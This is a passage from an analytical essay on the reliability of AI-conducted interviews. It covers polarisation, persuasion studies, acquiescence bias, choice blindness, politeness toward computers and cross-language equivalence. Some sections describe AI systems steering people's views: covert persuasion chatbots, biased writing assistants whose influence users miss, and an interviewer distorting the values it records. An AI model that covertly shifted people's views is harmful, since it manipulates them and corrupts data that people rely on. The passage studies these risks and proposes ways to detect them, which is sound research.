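| Polarisation, after AI interview | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

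The last interval is oddly lopsided, and its lower end may be a misprint for a figure closer to zero.

These effects are small. A polarisation score of 0.064 would result if, out of every 100 people, about six more moved one step outwards than one step inwards. The fixed question had effects of similar size, and the intervals overlap so much that the experiment cannot show whether the AI interview polarised people more than a plain "why" did. The university's announcement, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), attributes the polarisation to the conversation with the AI and does not mention that the fixed question had a similar effect.

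The AI interview made more people change their answers. If all the extra changes on immigration were by one step, about ten people in every 100 moved away from the middle of the scale after the AI interview and three moved towards it. After the fixed question, nearly all the extra movement was away from the middle. The AI interview may therefore have led some people to moderate their views, which would not show up in an average measure of polarisation.

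### Why the polarisation followed a closed question

Part of the explanation is how the researchers measured polarisation. They needed to compare answers from before and after the conversation, but people who talked to the AI first gave both of their closed answers after it. If the conversation had already polarised them, both answers would include the effect and the difference between them would be near zero. The lack of measured polarisation in that group therefore does not show that putting the interview first is safer.

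Another explanation, a psychological one, is that someone who has just ticked "agree" and is then asked for reasons has a position to defend. Austin and colleagues point to research showing that people often look for information that confirms what they have already said. People can also use values to defend a position. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994), a review of earlier research, concludes that people's existing attitudes can affect which values they consider relevant to an issue. A participant who opposes a policy and is asked why may cite fairness because it supports their opposition, even if it had little to do with why they first opposed the policy. An interviewer that starts with an opinion and then asks about the value behind it could record many such justifications.

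A small calculation supports the idea that people looked for reasons on their own side. Suppose someone has equally many considerations for and against a policy, and answers with the average of those that come to mind, where 1 is fully in favour and 0 is fully against. With only one consideration in mind, the answer is always at an extreme, half a point from the middle. With four drawn at random, the average distance from the middle is

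(2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 + 6 × 0) / 16 ≈ 0.19

because 2 of the 16 equally likely combinations are all on one side, 8 are split three to one, and 6 are evenly split. Thinking of more reasons at random should therefore make answers more moderate. The AI interview drew out more reasons, 0.75 more than the fixed question on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, yet answers became slightly more extreme. That suggests that the extra reasons were mostly on one side, although people may also have chosen stronger options simply because they felt surer after explaining themselves.

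Putting the AI interview first had a different effect. People in that group were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), while their answers on tariffs showed no such shift. The cause is unclear. Before each closed question, this group alone read a sentence that began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which may have encouraged a different kind of answer. Polarisation could also have raised average support for letting immigrants stay, which the sample already favoured, but it should then have lowered support for tariffs, which the sample opposed, and it did not. The model might also have encouraged sympathy for immigrants, though nobody could tell from the closed answers alone.

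The order also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production when the interview followed the closed question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs when the interview came first. The researchers tracked 41 reasons, and for 22% of them, how often people mentioned the reason differed between the two orders by more than chance would easily explain. A summary of what people value could therefore change even if the balance of opinion stayed the same.

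### How far a conversation can move people

Experiments in which a model tries to persuade people give a rough upper limit on how much an interviewer might shift people's views by accident. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Champion debaters moved them about 8 points, even with paid preparation and cash bonuses.

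The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims accounted for most of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Covert persuasion during everyday use had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, but they weren't told it would do this. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.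 Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Neither figure is a good estimate of a neutral interviewer's effect. The 21 points came from a model that was arguing a case, but an interviewer that follows its instructions makes few or no claims. The 1 point came from a chatbot that had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas an interviewer chooses the topic and keeps the person on it. An interviewer also has no single position to push people toward, so it could distort many individual statements while barely changing the average.

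Hackenburg and colleagues asked many of the same people again five to ten months after the conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about the participants, and it fits the idea that people return to stored attitudes. But an interview records each answer a few seconds after the interviewer's last remark, when any influence is likely to be near its strongest, so the later fading doesn't make the recorded answers more accurate.

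A model can change people's beliefs without being told to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which one version of an AI had no instruction to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counter-arguments. It lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the version told to persuade. Only a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counter-arguments was clearly less effective. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but very probably preserved more than half of the effect. This suggests that a rule against giving facts or counter-arguments would protect interview answers better than a rule against trying to persuade. A helpful correction, such as clearing up a participant's misunderstanding of how a chatbot works, could change their answer as much as a deliberate argument.

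People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. People may therefore simply give way when an AI interviewer raises an objection to test their views.

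*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. It found no evidence that conversations meant to strengthen those views did so. These results need not contradict the polarisation in the Ohio State and Houston experiment, which measured how extreme the answers were and in which nobody instructed the AI to take a side. They suggest that researchers should ask people how sure they are, as well as what they think.

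Of these results, the 0.35-point shift on immigration comes closest to showing the effect of a neutral interview. It equals about 0.18 standard deviations, which is half the effect of the open persuasion and five times the effect of the covert persuasion. If about 50% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a shift of this size would typically change that share by around 7 percentage points. The effect on tariffs was too small to detect, so a single correction for all topics would not work.

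### How a model's leanings could enter unasked

A model can influence people without recommending anything. Rahman and colleagues had 200 US adults advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants completed part of a standard values questionnaire, rating on a six-point scale how much they resembled the people it described. The researchers compared *personal focus* (values such as achievement, power, pleasure and independence) with *social focus* (values such as concern for others, tradition and security).

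Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed the second dilemma, and only that one, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The model was prompted to act as a thinking partner, without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Compared with the fixed text, the conversations moved people towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On average, all the groups leaned towards social focus at the start, but the three that talked to a model leaned towards personal focus afterwards. A researcher would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about which mattered more to these people by measuring their values just before the conversation or just after it. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference from the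 control group had almost vanished.

The shift is as large as the one from the openly persuasive conversation in the political experiment, but the comparison is rough. With 50 people per model, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so the real effect could be much smaller. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra time spent on the dilemma may have had an effect. Every conversation began with a message asking the model for the main things to weigh, so the model supplied considerations, which an interviewer should not do.

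The experiment also does not prove that the models' own values caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues cite audits which found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, even when researchers paraphrase or translate the questions. But the audits also show that a model's answers vary with wording, and in actual use the values it expresses depend on the task and partly mirror the user's. A tendency to stress individual achievement could explain the shift towards personal focus. A simpler explanation is that talking through a stranger's career or family problem brings the stranger's personal interests to mind, whoever the partner is. A group that talked to human thinking partners would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

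All three models moved people in almost the same direction, which matters for studies that use several models to offset one another's habits. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested and Grok the least. Two interviewers with the same leaning might therefore influence answers to different degrees, although how well a model argues may have little to do with how much its questions influence people.

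An interviewer's leanings can affect the values it records in several ways. Suppose a woman says she wants AI to help her look after her father without losing her job. The interviewer has to choose which topic to pursue. If it usually asks about the job, her statement will probably be about independence or achievement rather than the duty or love she would probably express if asked about her father. It may then offer an example, such as a system that reminds him to take his medicine, and she may agree that safety is what she wants. Or it may raise an objection by asking whether constant monitoring would take away his dignity. She might never have mentioned dignity, but after that question it would be strange to say it didn't matter.

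Each of these turns could pass a check for leading questions, because the influence comes from which topics the interviewer asks about. Researchers would have to look for it across many interviews. They could take everyone whose first answer mentions both work and family, and count how often the interviewer follows up on each. If it asks about work twice as often as family across thousands of such interviews, the model has a bias that no single transcript would reveal. Examples and objections are easier to control, since researchers can ban them or have the software choose at random from a balanced list.

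Experiments with writing assistants show that people often miss this kind of influence. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. In related work, most participants did not notice the influence, warnings did not reduce it, and an interactive assistant had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Those assistants were deliberately biased and supplied words for people to use, so they should have larger effects than an interviewer that only asks questions. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, participants' opinions of the model did not significantly predict how far their values shifted.

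### Whether reflection improves the answer

Defenders of AI interviews can accept that people's answers change and argue that they change for the better. Many people have had little time to think about what they want from AI. If a few good questions help them notice a conflict or remember something they care about, their later answers may represent them better. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of private weighing of reasons "deliberation within". On this view, a worthwhile interview should change at least some people's answers.

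Asking people to reflect before they answer has clear merit, especially when the results will inform rules that affect people for years. But more reflection does not always produce a more representative answer. In one of their experiments, Maio and Olson found that after people had analysed their reasons, their ratings of a value were worse at predicting their related attitudes. This happened only among high self-monitors, people who adjust their behaviour to suit the situation. Perhaps they gave the reasons that sounded best and then rated the value to match. Or reflection may have improved their values before their attitudes had changed accordingly, so the result alone does not show which rating was better.

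When an interview changes a participant's values, the source of the change matters more than its size. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception. In an interview, even honest persuasion would spoil the data. A participant who sincerely accepts a good argument from the interviewer has not been wronged. But if 80,000 people hear the same argument, the study will report the resulting view as a public value even though it came partly from one model. A developer that trains its next model on the results would then be teaching it the previous model's opinion, which would appear to have the public's approval.

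When people change their values for their own reasons, this risk does not arise. Such changes should go in different directions for different people, depending on what they already care about, and should not depend on which model asked the questions.

### A before-and-after test

An experiment could test whether the interview changes the values it records. Participants would complete a short values questionnaire before the session, straight after it and a month later, with different but equivalent items each time. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four sessions: an unrelated task, writing answers to fixed "why" questions, an interview with one AI interviewer, or an interview with another. Both interviewers would follow the same guide and be forbidden to give opinions, but their prompts would give them opposite outlooks, for instance one that puts personal freedom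 first and one that puts community first. The researchers would have to explain these outlooks to participants afterwards.

Let *v* be a person's score before the interview and *m* the interviewer's own position on the same scale, which researchers can estimate by having the model complete the questionnaire many times. The change in the person's score is then roughly

*r* + λ(*m* − *v*) + *e*

where *r* is the average change from reflection and from answering the questionnaire again, λ is the fraction of the distance to the interviewer's position that people move, and *e* is chance. Random assignment makes *r* and the average *v* about equal in the two interview groups, as long as both interviewers prompt the same amount of reflection. Subtracting one group's average change from the other's leaves

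λ(*m*_A − *m*_B)

so the researchers can calculate λ. Suppose that the interviewers' positions are 5 and 2 on a six-point scale, that participants start at 3.5 on average, and that they move up by 0.25 points with interviewer A and by 0.10 with B. Then λ is 0.15/3, or 0.05, and *r* is 0.175. An ordinary interviewer with a position of 4.5 would steer people by about 0.05 points, and most of the change that it produced would not be steering. The group with the unrelated task shows how much of *r* comes from repeating the questionnaire, and the group that wrote answers shows how much reflection people manage without an AI.

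Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two interviewers with 80% probability would take about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier scores would reduce this to about 590 if the scores before and after correlate at 0.79, the average Rahman and colleagues found between equivalent parts of their questionnaire. The test also assumes that an outlook given in a prompt affects an interview in the same way as a leaning from training, which may not be true.

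The opening questionnaire may itself change the interview's effect. The Ohio State and Houston experiment suggests that people who have already committed themselves to an answer may use the interview to defend it. A random half of each group should therefore skip the questionnaire. If their later scores differ from those of people who completed it, the questionnaire has changed the interview's effect.

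Transcripts may help identify which participants the interviewer influenced, which average scores cannot do. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's written advice with the model's messages in that person's conversation, and with the same model's messages to another participant about the same dilemma. The share of distinct content words in the advice that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. Some of that overlap may reflect the participant's influence on the model, because models often repeat what people have just told them. A stricter test would count only words and reasons that the interviewer introduced first.

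A month later, the researchers could show each participant both sets of answers, along with the reasons given and who raised each one first, and ask which answers they stand by. If most participants keep the later answers and cite reasons of their own, the defence based on reflection is well supported. If they return to the earlier ones, or cite only reasons the interviewer raised, then the interview was recording values it had introduced.

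## Agreement, politeness and candour towards a machine

Asking people to confirm an answer, or a summary of it, is a useful check only if they are willing to say no. Many people find it easier to say yes. The tendency to agree with a statement or question whatever its content is called acquiescence bias. It affects ordinary questionnaires, and an AI interviewer risks it whenever it reads its interpretation back to a participant. People may also judge a machine more leniently when it asks about itself, or tell it things they would hide from a person.

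### Measuring the wish to agree

Researchers measure acquiescence by running a split-ballot experiment with a statement and its opposite. Without the bias, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. Schuman and Presser found that 59.6% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, but only 43.2% disagreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame.

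The size of the gap depends heavily on who takes part. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed a 2020 experiment in which Americans judged true and false claims about the 2016 election. The gap between the two versions averaged about 15 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment in 2025, the gap was 12 points among 2,193 people on the same online platform and 5 points among 3,036 people on a better-quality panel. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* estimates that roughly 10% of people agree with nearly everything.

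According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, less educated and less informed people agree more readily, especially when an interviewer is present. The effect of education is easy to get wrong. In the 2020 data, the platform had recorded 14 people's education as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the original analysis treated the code as a real number. After Cruz and colleagues removed those 14 people, the bias appeared to be strongest among people with postgraduate degrees. On the better panel, education made no difference. They concluded that the pattern came from inattentive or dishonest respondents, some of whom probably claimed degrees they did not have. Dropping people who failed attention checks weakened the pattern but did not remove it. Researchers who compare educated and less educated participants in AI interviews could likewise mistake a difference in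 carelessness for a difference in values.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) set out three main explanations for acquiescence in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Some people may agree out of politeness, because they dislike friction. Others may defer to an interviewer or researcher who seems to have higher status and to believe the statement. People may also agree to save effort, since it is easier to think of reasons why a statement could be true than to look for reasons why it is false.

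All three explanations have some support, and they lead to different expectations about AI interviewers. If politeness is the main cause, people should agree less with a machine than with a person, unless the machine seems like a person. Deference could make them agree more, because a model's fluent, knowledgeable writing may make it seem like an authority. Low effort does not depend on whether the interviewer is a person or a machine, and should matter most late in a long interview or when the statement is long.

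### What it does to a percentage

Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with any statement, that everyone else answers truthfully, and that a share *p* of both groups hold some value. The share who agree with a statement of that value is

a + (1 − a)p

Suppose 10% of respondents agree with any statement, and a value is held by 30% of these habitual agreers and 30% of everyone else. If a study asks respondents whether they agree with a statement of the value, 37% agree. If the statement is reversed, only the truthful holders of the value disagree, so the study finds 27%. The 10-point difference between the two results equals the share of habitual agreers. A forced choice between two opposing statements removes the option of simply agreeing. If habitual agreers then pick at random, 32% of the sample choose the value, and if the format makes them think about it, 30% do.

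The error is worst for rare values. If only 5% of people hold a value, an agree/disagree question records 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure. Averaging the original and reversed versions gives 9.5%, which is still too high. Averaging pulls every figure towards 50% because it counts habitual agreers as half for and half against.

In an experiment that Pew Research Center cites, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. When others had to choose between military strength and diplomacy, only 33% chose strength. For acquiescence alone to explain this difference, about a third of the population would have to agree with any statement. Mentioning diplomacy probably caused part of the difference by giving people an alternative to consider. A forced choice can therefore reduce acquiescence while introducing a wording effect.

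Questions whose answer options fit the subject, such as how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient, usually give better data than agree/disagree questions. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in experiments within the European Social Survey and found that agree/disagree questions produced answers of much lower quality. One reason is that disagreement can mean opposite things. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. Eye-tracking research cited by the SOM Institute (2023), a Swedish survey centre, indicates that people also process questions with fitted options more intensively.

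### When the interviewer supplies the statement

An AI interviewer that asks "So what matters to you is staying in control, is that right?" is asking an agree/disagree question, so each explanation for acquiescence applies. To say no, a participant has to correct the interviewer and probably type an explanation. They may also feel that the model has put the thought better than they could. Because the model builds the statement from the participant's own words, it is rarely completely wrong, and "yes" may only mean "close enough". The visual-effects artist who accepted the phrase "mental bandwidth" may have meant only that.

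*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* measured how often people accept a wrong interpretation. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited about 1,800 US adults from an online panel and assigned about 600 to each of three groups, which received confirmation probes, requests for elaboration or no follow-ups. For the confirmation probes, a model sorted each open-ended answer into a category as soon as the person sent it, then asked whether the category was correct. The model asked at most one follow-up per question.

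Human coders later sorted samples of 100 answers to each question into the same categories. The table compares how often respondents and coders rejected the category the model assigned. Its last column counts all the answers on which the coders and the model differed, including those where the model missed a category.

| Question | Categories respondents rejected | Categories coders rejected | All answers coded differently by coders |
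|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 4% | 20% | 27% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 4% | 33% | 28% |
| Preferred news source | 7% | 39% | 29% |
| Main occupation | 8% | 22% | 17% |

If the coders were right, respondents let most of the wrong categories pass. Even if every category they rejected was wrong, they caught at most 12% of the errors about economic reasons, 18% of those about news sources and 20% of those about national problems. They did better on whether the economy is good or bad, where they may have caught up to 44%. A mistake there reverses a person's view, which is easier to notice than a slightly wrong reason, and a person's account of their values is much more like a reason than a choice between good and bad.

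Some of these apparently mistaken choices were probably correct. Respondents knew what they had meant, while the coders had only the text. Each of the coders' percentages could also easily be several points off, because there were 100 answers per question. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, whereas the coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers. Many people whose answer fitted none of the categories seem to have accepted one anyway.

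The errors affected the totals less than the individual records. Category frequencies correlated strongly with those from the other versions of the survey (0.75 to 0.88), and people who rejected a category often chose a similar one. Researchers who only want to know which national problems people mention most could accept such errors, but they are a bigger problem for a developer who treats each approved statement as a person's considered view.

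Asking for elaboration produced more specific answers with more explanation. It also lengthened the average session from three minutes to six and made people two to three percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. Confirmation probes did not noticeably increase drop-out or reduce satisfaction, but this may make them look better than they are, because saying yes takes almost no effort. For interviews about values, elaboration seems worth the extra time because it leaves the participant's own words in the transcript.

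The fieldwork took place from 15 to 17 July 2024 with SmartProbe, a model adapted from the GPT-3 family. The model received the names of the categories but no examples. Current models would assign fewer wrong categories, but people might get worse at noticing the remaining mistakes, because a more capable model's mistakes are likely to sound more plausible.

Approval rates can therefore be high even when the check achieves little. Suppose a model summarises 15% of participants' views wrongly, and participants reject 20% of the wrong summaries and 2% of the right ones. They would approve 95% of all summaries, but 13% of the approved summaries would still be wrong, compared with 15% before the check.

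### Defending answers that people never gave

People accept not just small errors, such as a wrong category for a news source, but also moral and political positions opposite to their own, and they argue for them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues called this choice blindness. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

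Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended this to moral views in 2012. On a paper form, 160 people in Sweden rated their agreement with 12 statements about issues such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the form. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the ratings they had already given. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

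A study of the 2010 Swedish election tested something closer to asking people to approve a summary. Voters answered questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed, and the researchers secretly altered some answers so that each person appeared to favour the opposite coalition. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. The researchers then added up the answers and showed people the resulting political score, which 92% accepted as their own. Afterwards, 48% were willing to consider voting for the other coalition.

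In a later replication in Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) also found that people accepted altered political answers, but their voting intentions did not change. Answers given with strong agreement and confidence were much harder to manipulate. People were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not reported anything wrong. This suggests that a question about confidence could pick up doubts that a yes-or-no question misses.

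Errors in an AI interviewer's summary could be either easier or harder to catch than these tricks. Participants in Sweden had little reason to be suspicious because they believed they were looking at their own marks on their own form. A summary is openly someone else's wording, which invites more scrutiny. However, a summary rarely reverses a view. It is more likely to present one wish among several as the main one, or a practical reason as a moral principle, and people may overlook such changes more easily than a reversal.

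Asking people to explain a wrong summary of their values does not solve the problem, because they can produce reasons for it. A follow-up such as "Why is that so important to you?" could even lead them to sincerely believe the summary. In experiments published in 2018, Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political answers and found that their attitudes shifted towards the false answers. The shift was larger among people who had argued for the altered answer, and some of it remained a week later.

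### Whether people are polite to computers

Politeness can also affect what people say about the interviewer. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported experiments in which people completed a tutoring session on a computer and then rated the computer's performance, either on that computer, on another one or on paper. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer, and the result held when the computer used a voice. People similarly soften criticism when a teacher asks for their opinion face to face.

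In Anthropic's December 2025 study, Claude also questioned its own users, and it rated 67% of them as positive about AI. If people are polite to the model questioning them, their answers were more positive than their views. The comparison is imperfect, because the interviewer asked about AI in general and many people's complaints may have concerned other products. It is also unclear what would count as "another computer". A participant might see a new conversation, a different version of Claude and another company's chatbot as separate parties, or as the same kind of thing.

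Later evidence casts doubt on the effect. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to small handheld computers. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar ran the same type of experiment as the original, with desktop computers, and found no sign that people still treated them politely. Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, people could be polite to language models now and become less polite as they get used to them. Researchers tracking attitudes to AI over several years could then mistake the drop in politeness for growing dissatisfaction.

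Experiments that compare a program with a supposed human partner show that people treat the two differently. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, 130 students discussed by text which items would help them survive in a desert. Everyone received replies from the same script, but some believed another student was writing them and the rest believed a program was. Those who thought they were talking to a person wrote 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for the others. They also averaged 11.9 remarks that were hostile or concerned the relationship (such as compliments, personal disclosures and direct agreement), compared with 2.8.

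The students who believed they were talking to a program tried to influence their partner less often, which fits the later finding that people argue back less when they think an AI is replying. They also gave in to their partner less, which is evidence against the idea that people agree with machines out of politeness. That leaves low effort as a likely explanation for the false confirmations in the NORC survey, where saying yes took a single tap.

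Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview with a recorded voice, telling half that it was a person and half that it was an intelligent computer. Students smiled more at the supposed person and did more to fill silences, which Aharoni and Fridlund interpreted as attempts to make a good impression. The two groups rated the interviewer about equally, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference. The result still shows that people can behave less politely towards a computer without rating it lower, so behaviour and ratings need separate tests.

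None of these experiments used a language model as the interviewer. Software in 2003 returned stock replies, while a current model's replies draw on what the participant has said and sound sympathetic. If people become polite when a partner seems to understand them, the older results could underestimate how polite they are to a current model.

### When people are more candid with a machine

Talking to a machine makes people more honest about some subjects. People tend to give answers that make them look good to whoever is asking, which is called social desirability bias. Pew Research Center notes that people understate their drug use and racial bias and overstate their charitable giving and church attendance, and that the bias can be greater when an interviewer is present. When Pew moved its US surveys from telephone interviewers to an online panel, trends on sensitive subjects such as personal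 finances and religious attendance changed more than others.

In 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues reported a particularly large difference between answers given by computer and on paper. In a survey of American males aged 15 to 19, some heard the questions through headphones and answered on a laptop, while others filled in a paper form. Of those who used the laptop, 5.5% reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who used paper. Neither group had to answer an interviewer aloud, so the computer seems to have offered a kind of privacy that paper did not.

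Researchers usually assume that more admissions mean more accurate answers, but Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) were able to check. They asked university graduates about matters such as low grades and compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates reported more embarrassing facts, and reported them more accurately, on the web than to a telephone interviewer. Results for an automated voice system fell in between.

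The advantage extends to conversation, at least when people believe nobody is listening. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked about their health and feelings with an animated interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a person was operating it. They also tried less to manage the impression they gave, and showed sadness more openly.

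But making a machine more like a person can make people less candid with it. Ryan Schuetzler and colleagues (2018) compared several chatbots that asked both sensitive and ordinary questions. On the sensitive ones, people gave more socially desirable answers to chatbots whose replies were more relevant to what they had said. Relevant replies are one of an AI interviewer's main advantages over a questionnaire because they draw out longer answers, but they may also make those answers more flattering to the participant.

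People are likely to be more candid with a machine when they mainly fear another person's judgement, as with illness, debt or drug use, and less candid when the machine seems to be judging them or they worry about who will read the transcript. An employee may tell a chatbot about a drinking problem but not about using AI against company rules, especially if the employer provides the account. Anthropic interviews people through their own accounts and may keep the transcripts for years, so some participants may be thinking of Anthropic when they answer Claude.

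Candour about values is also hard to check because there are no records to compare the answers with. Someone who tells an AI that they care more about money than about helping others may be admitting something they would hide from a person, or may be answering carelessly because nobody is there. Researchers could test this by giving participants a small bonus and letting them donate part of it to charity. If people's answers about their own generosity predicted their donations better when they were talking to an AI than to a human interviewer, that would be good evidence of candour.

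### Making agreement mean something

The simplest remedy is to replace "Is that right?" with a choice. The interviewer could ask whether the participant mainly wants control over the result, enjoys doing the work, or means something else. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* suggests showing the model's reading as the default or suggested choice. A marked default would still give people an easy way to agree, so it would be better to show the options in random order with none selected. The alternatives also have to be plausible, because offering the model's reading next to two weak ones would still amount to asking for confirmation.

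Researchers can measure the remaining acquiescence by reversing comparisons at random. The interviewer would ask half the participants whether control matters more to them than speed, and the other half whether speed matters more than control. As with reversed statements, the gap between the share who say yes to the first question and the share who say no to the second estimates how many people would agree with either version. This would not lengthen the interview.

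A stricter test deliberately gives some participants a wrong summary. At the end of the interview, a random few hundred people would see a summary in which the software had replaced one sentence with something they did not say. The share who object, *d*, shows how much an approval is worth. If *f* is the share of accurate summaries that people reject, and *R* is the rejection rate for ordinary summaries, the share of ordinary summaries that are wrong is

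w = (R − f) / (d − f)

In the earlier example, people rejected 20% of wrong summaries, 2% of right ones and 4.7% overall. The formula gives 0.027/0.18, or 15%, which is the true error rate, even though 95% of participants approved their summaries. To estimate *f*, researchers could show each person in another group a summary made up only of that person's own sentences. The method assumes that planted errors are about as noticeable as real ones, so planting a reversed opinion would make the check look better than it is. A wrong emphasis or an invented reason would be a fairer test.

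The choice blindness experiments show why this test needs care. The software should reveal and correct the planted sentence immediately, before anyone has to explain or defend it. Researchers would also need an ethics review and should exclude the altered text from the results.

To avoid the deception, the interviewer could tell everyone that the summary contains one deliberate mistake and ask them to find and correct it. Nobody could then finish by just saying yes, and people who correct a different sentence may have found a real error. The task takes longer and could feel like an exam, so it might work best on a summary of two or three sentences. Asking how well the corrected summary fits, on a scale from "poorly" to "exactly", would also reveal some of the doubt that people in the Argentine study felt but did not express.

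None of this removes politeness towards the product. When the questions are about a company's own AI, another party should put them to at least some of the participants and receive the answers. A university could randomly assign users to an interview by the company's model, an interview by another developer's model, or a written form. Within each group, it could tell half that the company would read their individual answers and the other half that the company would see only totals. Comparing the groups would show whether people are kinder about a model when it interviews them, and comparing the halves would show whether they are more cautious when they expect the company to read their individual answers.

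If 67% of people expressed a positive view to the company's model and 62% did so to another model, the university would need about 1,430 people per interviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both models would have to use the same interview guide, and the people coding the answers should not know which model conducted each interview. Otherwise, a difference in probing or coding could be mistaken for politeness.

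## Asking the same question in many languages

The December 2025 interviews took place in 70 languages, and Anthropic used them to compare regions of the world. Such comparisons are fair only if the questions have measurement equivalence, meaning they measure the same thing in the same way across languages or groups.

### How a correct translation can ask a different question

For decades, international surveys have asked whether "most people can be trusted". The words are easy to translate, but Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that "most people" covers different people in different places. They used surveys from 51 countries to compare answers to this question with answers about trust in particular groups, such as neighbours and strangers. In rich Western countries, "most people" tended to include strangers, while in countries with a Confucian tradition it referred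 more to people respondents already knew. China therefore looked much more trusting on the standard question than it did after the researchers corrected for this difference.

Words for values can differ in meaning between languages even when dictionaries treat them as equivalent. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued in 2004 that the English word "happy" describes an everyday contentment, while its usual equivalents in German, French, Polish and Russian describe something rarer and more intense. If so, a Briton who says they are happy and a German who says they are not may feel equally well. But vocabulary can't explain every difference between countries. Ronald Inglehart pointed out in 1990 that German-, French- and Italian-speaking Swiss all reported more satisfaction with their lives than people in Germany, France and Italy, who answered in the same languages.

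Follow-up questions can reveal what people take a phrase to mean. In 2014 Dorothée Behr and colleagues asked people in six countries what they had in mind when they answered a survey question about civil disobedience. People in some countries thought of violence more often than people in others, which helps explain why support for it varied. An AI interviewer could ask such follow-up questions routinely, which is an advantage over a questionnaire.

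Grammar can also change a question. The magic-wand question asks what AI would do "for you". A French version must use either *tu*, which is familiar and singular, or *vous*, which is polite or plural, and the choice makes the conversation more intimate or more formal. The value of "control", which one participant's interviewer called central, is even harder to translate. The French verb *contrôler* often means to check, so someone who agrees that they want to *contrôler* the result may only want to inspect it.

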